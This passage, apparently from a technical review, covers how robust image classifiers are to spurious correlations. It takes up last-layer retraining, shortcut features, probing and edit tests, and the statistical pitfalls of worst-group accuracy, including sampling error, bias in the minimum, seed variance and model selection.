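In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old, and called the gains a "free lunch". In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested a possible explanation, neural collapse, in which the activations for each class shrink towards a single point during training. Under this explanation, the majority groups determine where that point lies, and retraining on fresh data lets the last layer escape the bias because those data don't collapse in the same way. Hill and colleagues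 rejected the explanation because the collapse didn't occur within the usual length of training on any of four benchmarks.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining tended to raise worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it lowered accuracy when they were less balanced. A last layer retrained at a given ratio scored much like a whole network trained at that ratio. Most of the gain that had seemed to come from retraining itself came from unnoticed balancing of the data. On Waterbirds, the researchers had retrained on part of the validation set, where the groups are more even.

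The earlier conclusion still holds, because a linear layer can't recover the bird from activations that don't contain it. But a low retrained score doesn't necessarily mean the feature is missing. Retraining has no built-in preference for the target feature, so a layer fitted to 95% aligned images may rely on the background again. Only a failure on balanced data is evidence that the network lacks the feature, and comparing two networks requires retraining sets with the same balance. Hill and colleagues add that the method assumes ordinary training learns both features, which still lacks a substantial theoretical justification.

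### When training suppresses the target feature

A later proof shows that the assumption can fail. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small network on inputs with many coordinates, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, a rule called XOR that neither coordinate reveals alone. The third coordinate is the easy feature, and it matches the label except on a share $\lambda$ of the examples (the mix rate).

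Training has two stages. In the first, the easy feature grows exponentially fast and soon determines nearly every answer. In the second, the network is confidently right on the aligned examples, so their loss is tiny and they barely change the weights. The conflicting examples still have a high loss, but if there are too few of them, the XOR rule barely grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, when the mix rate shrinks fast enough as the number of coordinates increases, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

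With a constant mix rate the result can differ. In simulations with a large enough $\lambda$, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the easy feature, so the network split into two parts. For an idealized single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the target feature grows once the easy one has settled:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

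This is about 0.28 at a mix rate of 5%, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. The target feature would need roughly three times as long to catch up at 1% as at 5%, and about twenty times as long at 0.1%. A run that stops too early would leave the feature weak, and last-layer retraining could then recover little from it.

The network in the proof has two layers and no pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about Waterbirds, where pretraining supplies the bird features. It fits better with another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, who joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a harder picture and trained networks from scratch. When the two were completely correlated, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A retrained last layer could still classify the harder picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When 1% or 5% of the training examples broke the correlation,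 the retrained layer could classify all three kinds of picture nearly as well as a network trained on the harder picture alone.

Some of the damage in real networks is also in earlier layers, where a new last layer can't repair it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks on two versions of the same data. In the "clean" version the background was unrelated to the bird, and in the "skewed" version it almost always matched. They had one network in each pair share some of its layers with the other to work out which layers cause the loss of accuracy.

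For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error rate on clean test images was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Retraining only the last layer of the skewed model on clean data recovered about two thirds of the difference, which would leave an error rate of about 7.5%. The other third came from earlier layers that had stopped passing on useful information about the bird. Across the pretrained networks and datasets in this comparison, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the increase in error. However, only about 0.4% of the skewed data were conflicting images, so these shares may not hold for the standard Waterbirds training set.

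### Good scores for the wrong reason

The title of Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, is a reply to Kirichenko and colleagues. They repeated the method on Waterbirds with much the same result, then tried it on the ISIC skin images, pasting coloured patches onto some malignant lesions because only benign ones had them. These are the group accuracies:

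| Skin images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. The usual definition takes the worst group after retraining, which is now benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%. Part of the change looks like a threshold shift towards "malignant".

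The patch still seems to matter after retraining. Accuracy is higher on images with a patch than on those without, by 18 points for benign images and 13 for malignant ones. If the patch simply pushed answers towards "benign", it would lower accuracy on malignant images. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones. Every malignant image with a patch has a pasted one, in both the retraining and test data, so a classifier that detected the pasting would score very well on that group without using the lesion.

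A model could also score well by using a third property that tracks the target feature in the validation set. Balancing the groups can't remove this correlation, because it breaks only the link between the label and the attribute that defines the groups. If the waterbirds in Waterbirds happened to come from sharper photographs, sharpness would predict the label equally well on land and on water, and a model could use it to score well in all four groups.

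Le and colleagues found that retraining had set 96% of the classifier's last-layer weights to zero for the skin images and 65% for Waterbirds. They also drew activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the answer. In some benign images with a patch, the highlighted area had moved from the patch to the lesion. In others, the lesion now contributed most, but the patch still contributed.

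The maps for single neurons suggest why. Some neurons responded to the patch or the image border, and retraining had switched these off. Others responded only to the lesion. A third group responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't, and retraining had kept some of these. A last layer can give such a neuron more or less weight, but it can't separate the neuron's two signals.

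These maps are weaker evidence than the group accuracies. Le and colleagues show a few examples, and they acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate and that findings on skin images may not apply to other data. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) later makes this kind of inspection more systematic by introducing a "neuron spurious score" that measures how strongly a single neuron depends on a spurious feature.

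### Class and attribute information

*Correct-N-Contrast* approaches the same question by measuring what the activations encode. One of its measures is the mutual information between the activations and a property such as the type of bird. Another is the alignment loss, the average distance between the activations of two images from the same class but different groups, such as waterbirds on land and on water. If $z$ stands for an image's activations and $G$ and $G'$ are the two groups, it is

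$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x\in G}\sum_{x'\in G'}\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert$$

On a dataset of coloured digits, worst-group accuracy fell as the researchers strengthened the link between colour and digit, while alignment loss and information about colour both rose. Accuracy fell especially sharply once the activations held more information about colour than about the digit, even if information about the digit was still high.

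The training method of the same name tries to lower the alignment loss. A first, ordinary model guesses each image's spurious attribute. A second model then learns to give similar activations to images of the same class with different guesses, and dissimilar activations to images of different classes with the same guess. The researchers compared this with versions that pick the images to push apart, or all the pairs, by simpler rules. On Waterbirds they found:

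| How the method picks pairs | Worst-group accuracy | Information about the bird | Information about the background | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs by class alone | 62.3% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Pushes apart different classes | 82.2% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Pushes apart equal guesses | 86.1% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Full method | 88.5% | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

All four networks encode the bird about equally well, but they vary in how much they encode about the background, and their worst-group accuracies differ by 26 points. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to conclude from the lowest score that the network hasn't learned the bird. Alignment loss follows accuracy less closely, since the third version has both a higher alignment loss and a higher accuracy than the second. On CelebA, information about the attribute doesn't perfectly match the order of the accuracies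 either.

The researchers also prove that, within a class, the gap between worst-group and average loss is at most

$$B\,C_1 L_{\text{align}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $B$ limits the size of the last layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the activations, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups in the class and $n_g$ is the size of its smallest group. For the 56 waterbirds on land and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about $0.73\,C_2$. The gap can't exceed $C_2$ in any case, so the bound supports the idea that better alignment helps but can't predict a score on this dataset.

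The theorem also holds in only one direction. Good alignment limits the gap, but a network can encode the background in full and still have no gap if its last layer doesn't use that information. Izmailov and colleagues retrained last layers to predict the background instead of the bird and reached about 91% on the worst group, the same level as for the bird. A good worst-group score can come from removing information about the easy feature or from reweighting.

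### Companion tests

An evaluator fits two linear probes to the activations at a given layer, one to predict the bird and one to predict the background. Last-layer retraining is the same as fitting the bird probe at the final layer. Bird probes at earlier layers show whether the network encoded the bird there and lost it by the final layer.

The probe's training and test data need balanced groups, because otherwise a "bird" probe may detect only the background. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem, that methods that test whether a network's layer encodes a concept also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. Probing the untrained or only pretrained network provides a baseline. A linear probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the network may encode the feature in a form that no linear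 classifier can read.

Probes show only what a network encodes. To find out what it uses, an evaluator changes only one feature and measures how the output changes. In Waterbirds, this means moving the same bird from land to water, then putting a different type of bird on the same background. The share of answers that change measures how much the model relies on the edited feature at the decision threshold. The average change in the score also captures the background's effect on a model like Q.

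*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a spurious score as the share of test examples for which adding a pattern raises the probability of a chosen class by more than a small amount. Networks learned such patterns from as few as one to three training examples in datasets of 50,000 or more. Groups that small would rarely appear in a validation set, but an evaluator can create as many test cases as they want by adding the pattern to existing examples.

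Real photographs are harder to edit than Waterbirds images, which are already made from cut-outs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes a study of lung images in which radiologists first looked for suspicious regions, such as arrows and side markers. The researchers then generated versions of the images with a different COVID-19 status to highlight the relevant and spurious features.

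An edit can introduce a new clue. Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the handwritten digit and noted that the empty half might still look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A control edit helps detect this kind of problem. If moving a bird from one forest to another changes the score as much as moving it to a lake, the model is reacting to the editing or to unfamiliar scenery. For the skin images, the equivalent control is to paste patches onto benign lesions too.

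The table combines these tests. "Retrained" means worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer on balanced data. The edits apply to the original model.

| Worst-group accuracy | Retrained | Other results | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Changing the easy feature often changes the answer | The network encodes the target feature, but the easy one outweighs it |
| Low | High | Changing the easy feature has little effect | Look for another cause, such as the threshold or unreliable labels |
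| Low | Low | A probe at an earlier layer finds the target feature | The network loses the feature before the last layer |
| Low | Low | No probe finds it | No evidence that the network encodes the feature |
| High | High | Changing the target feature changes the answer; changing the easy one shifts only the score | The model uses both, and the target feature outweighs the easy one |
| High | High | Changing the target feature changes the answer; changing the easy one has no effect | The model relies on the target feature |
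| High | High | Changing the target feature has little effect | A third property probably tracks it in the validation set |

Ordinary Waterbirds networks belong in the top row. A high retrained score there is useful to a developer who can replace the last layer, but the model already in use still misclassifies waterbirds on land.

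## Sampling error when the minority group is small

Worst-group accuracy often depends on fewer than two hundred examples. Only 180 photographs in the CelebA test set show blond men, so one more error lowers that group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. With a different 180 photographs, the same model would probably have scored a little higher or lower.

### The standard error of a group accuracy

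The standard error measures how much a score typically varies between samples of the same size. For a group of $n$ examples with observed accuracy $\hat p$, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 examples, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every example right, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for $z = 1.96$ is

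$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

These are the results for the smallest groups of the two image benchmarks, assuming an observed accuracy of 90%:

| Smallest group | Examples | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds validation (waterbirds on land) | 133 | 2.6 points | 83.7% to 94.0% |
| Waterbirds test (waterbirds on land) | 642 | 1.2 points | 87.4% to 92.1% |
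| CelebA validation (blond men) | 182 | 2.2 points | 84.8% to 93.6% |
| CelebA test (blond men) | 180 | 2.2 points | 84.7% to 93.6% |

In the more skewed version of Waterbirds, the validation set has 13 waterbirds on land. If a model classifies 12 of them correctly, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy on this group runs from 67% to 99%.

The standard error of the loss is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by $\sqrt n$, and a few confident mistakes can make it very large. Model A made two extremely confident mistakes on 50 examples, and its loss was 0.56 with a standard error of 0.38. If its true error rate is 4%, about 13% of 50-example samples would contain no mistakes, and its loss on those samples would be 0.01.

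### Gaps between methods

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods, mostly using figures from earlier papers. The table shows worst-group accuracy for six of them, with the variation between training runs where the paper reports it. ExMap infers the groups from heat maps of a model's decisions. NCT, the paper's own method, sorts training examples by whether the model classifies them correctly.

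| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 ± 1.6 | 40.3 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 89.3 ± 0.9 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 88.8 ± 0.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1 | 86.9 |
| ExMap | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| NCT | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 86.1 ± 0.9 |

Sampling error can't explain the gap between ERM and the other five methods. But those five are within 4.9 points of each other on CelebA, a difference of about nine images of blond men if blond men are the worst group for all five. Their order could easily change with a new test set.

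Comparing two models on the same photographs is somewhat more precise, because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases. Bowyer and colleagues take the difference between the two models' results on each example, then find the standard error of the average difference. Suppose one model is right on 160 of the 180 blond men and another on 155, with the first alone right on ten men and the second alone right on five. The difference is 2.8 points with a standard error of 2.1, compared with 3.5 for separate samples. The interval still runs from about −1.4 to 7.0 points, so the second model could be the better one. Published tables rarely allow this calculation, since it requires each model's answer to each example.

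### Why the minimum is too low

Suppose a validation set has four groups of 100 examples, and a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. Each observed accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, so one group will usually score a few points low by chance. The worst-group score is the lowest of the four observed accuracies, and it averages about 86.9%, which understates the model's true worst-group accuracy by about 3 points.

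In general, if $p_g$ is the true accuracy in group $g$ and $\hat p_g$ the observed one,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat p_g\big] \le \min_g p_g$$

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the mirror image of this for the maximum, so worst-group loss is too high on average for the same reason. The two sides are equal only if the group that is truly worst always comes out worst in the sample.

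The bias grows with the number of groups. This table gives the expected worst-group accuracy when the true accuracy is 90% everywhere:

| Number of groups | 100 examples in each | 400 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 84.1% | 76.1% |

The last column falls faster because dividing the same data into more groups also makes each group smaller. A coloured-digits benchmark used by Garg and colleagues has 25 groups with about 400 test images each. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would be about 76% on average.

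The bias doesn't cancel when comparing two models whose accuracy varies differently across groups. Suppose model E has a true accuracy of 90% in all four groups, while model F has 88% in one and 97% in the other three. With 100 examples per group, E's expected measured worst-group accuracy is 86.9%. F's is about 88.0%, because its weak group is almost always the lowest. F therefore scores higher on average, even though its true worst-group accuracy is two points lower.

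Methods such as Group DRO tend to even out accuracy across groups, so this bias should lower their measured worst-group accuracy more than ERM's. The effect is modest on the standard benchmarks. If every group had a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured group accuracy would be about one point too low on average on the Waterbirds and CelebA test sets, and about two points too low on the Waterbirds validation set. The bias matters most when group accuracies hardly differ. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that ERM's group accuracies vary very little on the ImageNetBG benchmark and concludes that the benchmark has no real worst group.

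Other summaries of group differences have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people equally into between 5 and 150 groups and calculated six measures of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst group. All six were too high on average, and increasingly so as the number of groups rose. For the variance between $K$ groups, they derive the exact size of the error:

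$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\hat p)\big] = \text{Var}(p) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \text{SE}_g^2$$

In the example with four groups at 90%, the true variance is zero, but the expected observed variance is 9 squared points, so the observed values would have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Worst-head accuracy is also a minimum, so the same argument applies once each head has been matched to a feature. With two heads and four groups, an evaluator who combines the two scores takes the lowest of eight accuracies. If all eight true accuracies are 90%, each estimate uses 100 examples, and the errors are independent, the expected minimum is about 85.6%. Because the heads are scored on the same examples, their errors may be correlated, which would make the bias smaller. Choosing the matching on the same data raises the score.

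### Differences between training runs

Sampling error concerns one fixed model. Retraining with another random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the data, so it produces a different model that may truly be better or worse on the minority group.

These differences can be very large. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Accuracy on the ordinary development set was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, which is too wide a range to be plausibly explained by sampling error.

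Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced this kind of variation mainly to the order of the training data. They trained a network 50 times under each of three conditions and measured the difference in error rates between men and women. Changing only the data order produced about as much variation as changing everything, while changing only the initial weights produced much less. The difference also fluctuated between passes through the data within a single run, long after overall performance had settled. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest using the variation between late passes to estimate the variation between runs, which takes less compute than training repeatedly. Their network had a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, so this shortcut needs checking against a few full runs before it is used with a large model.

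Some of the variation between seeds is luck rather than a real difference in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test set into halves of 5,000 images. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage was almost entirely luck. Jordan did find real differences between runs when the training and test data had different distributions, which is closer to the situation of a minority group. An evaluator can run the same check within the group. If runs that do well on half of the blond men also do well on the other half, the differences between runs are real.

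The variation between seeds can't replace a standard error either. If every run gets the same 90% of a group's images right, the variation between runs is zero, but the score still depends on how many hard images happened to be in the test set. Group DRO's ± 0.9 on CelebA is less than half the standard error of 2.2 points from the table of group sizes. Averaging over more runs reduces the error from variation between seeds but not the error from the choice of test images, because every run is tested on the same images.

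Three runs, a common number, also give a very rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one language model training configuration, two with accuracies near 76% and one with 68.7%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. After seeing this variation, the researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version.

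### Intervals for the worst group

The simplest remedy is to report an interval for every group. One general method is the bootstrap, which draws $n$ examples from the group at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap works for loss as well as accuracy, but it can't reflect mistakes that the sample doesn't contain. If a model classifies all 13 waterbirds on land correctly, every resample also scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 77% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and a similar Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval, performed best on simulated right-or-wrong scores.

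Bootstrapping the minimum makes the bias worse, because resampling adds a second round of noise to accuracies that are already noisy. With four groups of 100 examples, each with a true accuracy of 90%, the average observed minimum is 86.9% and the average bootstrap minimum is about 85.6%. Lum and colleagues found the same problem with the variance between groups. In simulations with 100 equally good groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance. After they subtracted both rounds of noise, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. Their corrected measure shows whether the groups differ, but not how bad the worst one is.

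A safer interval for the minimum combines the intervals of the separate groups. With four groups, the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction, calculating each interval at 98.75% instead of 95%, so that all four contain their group's true accuracy at least about 95% of the time. When they do, the true worst-group accuracy lies between the lowest lower end and the lowest upper end. For observed accuracies of 87%, 89%, 91% and 93% on 100 examples each, this gives an interval from 76% to 93%. The drawback is that the interval is wide, and it gets wider with more groups.

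Medical researchers use similar corrections when they test whether a model does worse on some patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with everyone outside it and applies a Bonferroni correction. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, compares a subgroup with people who differ from it on every attribute, such as women under 25 with men of 25 or older. That comparison would work poorly for spurious correlations, because the counterpart of waterbirds on land would be landbirds on water, the other conflicting group, and a model that follows the background fails on both.

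### Separating the choice of group from its score

The minimum group accuracy is biased because it uses the same examples to pick the worst group and to measure that group's accuracy. An evaluator can instead pick the worst group on one half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half. This removes the bias when all groups are equally accurate. Otherwise, the evaluator sometimes picks the wrong group, and the accuracy estimate is too high on average.

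This opposite bias can be the larger one. Suppose two groups of 100 examples have true accuracies of 86% and 90%. The ordinary minimum averages about 85.5%. If each group is split into halves of 50, the evaluator mistakes the better group for the worse one about 27% of the time, so the average result is about 87.1%. Splitting also raises the standard error by about 40%. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision. van Hasselt notes that no method is unbiased in general and suggests computing both kinds of estimate, since they are more likely to be accurate when they agree.

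*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) offers an alternative from clinical trials that uses all the data. The method adds random noise to the estimated effects for all candidate subgroups, repeats the selection many times, and uses the results to correct the estimate and its interval. The same idea could apply to a worst group.

Choosing the group before testing avoids this problem. If an evaluator decides in advance to report accuracy on blond men, the score is unbiased and uses all 180 photographs. Le and colleagues note that the smallest training group is generally also ERM's worst group at test time, but MultiNLI is an exception, so the evaluator should still report the other groups' accuracies.

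### Borrowing from other groups, or collecting more

Pooling uses the other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. In the empirical Bayes version, if $m$ is the average across groups and $\tau$ is the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracies, the pooled estimate is

$$\tilde p_g = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_g^2}\,(\hat p_g - m)$$

The larger a group's standard error, the closer its estimate moves to the average. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested this method and two related ones on hospital records. They divided 5,000 patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. All three methods were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. Their own method,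 which also uses information such as earlier hospital visits, gave intervals that were up to 20% narrower but still reliable. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that empirical Bayes still helped with 50 examples per group, though the advantage shrank as groups grew.

Pooling is risky when the aim is to find a shortcut, because the failing group may be unlike the others. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, $\tau$ is 5 points and a model correctly classifies 6 of 13 waterbirds on land. The standard error, calculated from the average accuracy, is 8.3 points, and the pooled estimate is 78%. An evaluator who saw only that estimate might miss a serious failure, so the raw count should appear next to it.

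Some organizations don't publish scores for very small groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes a rule in NAEP, a US school assessment, that a group must have at least 62 students for its score to be published. At 90% accuracy, an estimate from a group of that size has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The rule prevents some false alarms, but it also withholds scores for the groups we know least about.

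More conflicting examples reduce every kind of sampling error described here, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. An interval of about 2 points either side of 90% requires roughly 860 examples. At the rate in the CelebA test set, finding that many blond men by random sampling would take about 96,000 photographs. Searching for them directly would take far less work, but the estimate would be biased if the search favoured unusually easy or hard pictures.

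## Choosing models and stopping points by the worst group

A developer rarely trains just one model. They try several learning rates, penalties and batch sizes, save the network after each pass through the data (an epoch), and then have to decide which version to keep. If the validation set has group labels, the usual rule is to keep the version with the best worst-group score. With $\lambda$ for the settings and $t$ for the number of epochs, the choice is

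$$(\hat\lambda,\hat t)=\arg\max_{\lambda,\,t}\ \min_g\ \text{Acc}_g^{\text{val}}(\lambda,t)$$

Early stopping is the same search with only $t$ varying. A developer can also select by the lowest worst-group loss. This may lead to an earlier epoch than selecting by accuracy, because loss can rise late in training while accuracy is still improving.

Group DRO adjusts a network's weights to reduce its worst-group loss. The search above has much the same goal but works by trial and error, so it is part of training, even when the training loss ignores groups. It can also use more conflicting images than the training itself does. The standard Waterbirds validation set has 599, compared with 240 in the training set.

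### Group labels that enter through validation

Many methods described as needing no group labels use them at this point. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, list four methods that train or retrain without group labels but still need them for model selection. The best known is Just Train Twice, which works as follows:

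1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on a dataset in which each of those examples appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

The method relies on the first network's mistakes being mostly conflicting examples. If $T$ is too large, the network memorizes those examples and makes few mistakes to collect. If $T$ is too small, the mistakes include many ordinary examples that the network hasn't learned yet. Developers can't tell which has happened from the class labels alone, so they use the group labels in the validation set to choose $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$.

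Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much this choice matters. They compared Just Train Twice with ordinary training, Group DRO and four simple ways of balancing the data. Each method got 50 random combinations of settings on each of four datasets, with five runs per combination. The researchers then selected the settings and the epoch, once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by average validation accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group test accuracies, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments:

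| Method | Group labels in training? | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Sampling classes equally often | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Cutting classes to equal size | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Sampling groups equally often | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

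Changing the selection rule lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points. By comparison, Group DRO beat ERM by 7 points when both were selected by worst-group performance. ERM with group labels only for selection (73.5%) did better than Group DRO with group labels only for training (65.6%). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most in the validation set.

Just Train Twice lost almost 20 points and ended up below ERM. Repeating the difficult examples tends to lower average accuracy, so a developer who selects by the average will tend to reject the settings where the method works. On Waterbirds, for example, *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) lists average accuracies of 93.9% for Just Train Twice and 96.9% for ERM.

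ERM also scores much higher than usual on individual datasets. Most other studies put its worst-group accuracy on CelebA below 50%, but Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7%, compared with 75.6% for Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, the two methods scored 85.5% and 85.6%. A large search for the best worst-group accuracy seems to have given ERM most of the improvement that the second round of training in Just Train Twice was supposed to add. On CelebA, some of this improvement may come from the threshold effect that Seo and Han found, since a search over many epochs can find one at which the network happens to predict "blond" more often.

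A claim such as "ordinary training doesn't learn hair colour well enough to classify blond men" therefore depends on how someone chose the ordinarily trained model. Published comparisons are fair only if every method had a similar number of candidate models and stopping points and the same selection rule.

### Validation curves that don't settle

Worst-group accuracy can fluctuate during training, which makes it hard to choose a stopping epoch. Nguyen and colleagues plotted it for Group DRO on Waterbirds and found that the validation curve became unstable after about 100 epochs. The training curve did not show this instability and stayed close to 100% throughout.

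The validation images are the same at every epoch, so the swings come from changes in the network. But the validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so ten changed predictions can move that group's accuracy by 7.5 points. If a developer picks the epoch with the highest accuracy, some of that network's apparent advantage will be real and some will be chance on those 133 images.

Although regularization can stabilize training, Nguyen and colleagues found that the strong $\ell_2$ penalty Group DRO usually needs could destabilize it when set too high. With a penalty of 1 on CelebA, Group DRO failed altogether.

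Idrissi and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a linear classifier on a small artificial task with an easy feature, a target feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. When they sampled the groups equally often, the classifier learned the target feature at first, but its worst-group test accuracy fell as training went on, so it needed careful early stopping. Subsampling, which cuts the groups to equal size, worked without careful early stopping. It also lost the least in the table above when selection used the average. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first, partly because its performance stays stable over long training runs.

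Nguyen and colleagues' own method, CROIS (Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits), avoids much of the problem by using the worst group to select only a small part of the network:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on one part of the training data, and keep the epoch with the best average validation accuracy.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Retrain that layer with Group DRO on the other part of the data, which has group labels, and keep the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

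With 30% of the training data reserved for step 3, CROIS reached worst-group accuracies of 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA, compared with 86.0% and 88.3% for Group DRO on the full network with all the group labels. Average accuracy works as a criterion in step 1 because it is used there only to choose features, and networks with higher average validation accuracy generally gave better results after retraining. This pattern is consistent with the nearly linear relationship Izmailov and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

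The images used to retrain the last layer have to be separate from those used to train the rest of the network. When Nguyen and colleagues used the same images for both, worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA. The network had already memorized those images, so their losses were low and there was little for the last layer to correct.

### Selection from two examples

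The standard benchmarks have well over a hundred validation examples in every group. Delzer and Bender tested what happens with far fewer. Most of their datasets had 200 validation images, with only two in each minority group. For most correction methods, they chose settings and stopping points by average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies.

One of the methods they tested removes the shortcut from a network's activations at a single layer, which the developer has to choose. On one version of CelebA, validation accuracy was highest for layer 1 and test accuracy was highest for layer 6, so the rule picked a worse model. On Follicles, a microscope image dataset with more minority examples than the other datasets, the rule picked a model with an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set. A model that differed only in how the shortcut's direction was estimated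 would have reached 81.1%.

Wrong group labels made selection worse. In one experiment, Delzer and Bender estimated the groups by clustering heat maps of the network's decisions, and only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. Another method, which penalizes sensitivity to the shortcut, then produced 20 leading candidates whose test accuracies varied widely in ways their validation scores did not reflect. The top-ranked candidate scored 57.0% on the test set, while the twelfth would have roughly matched the 68.7% scored by the model chosen with correct labels.

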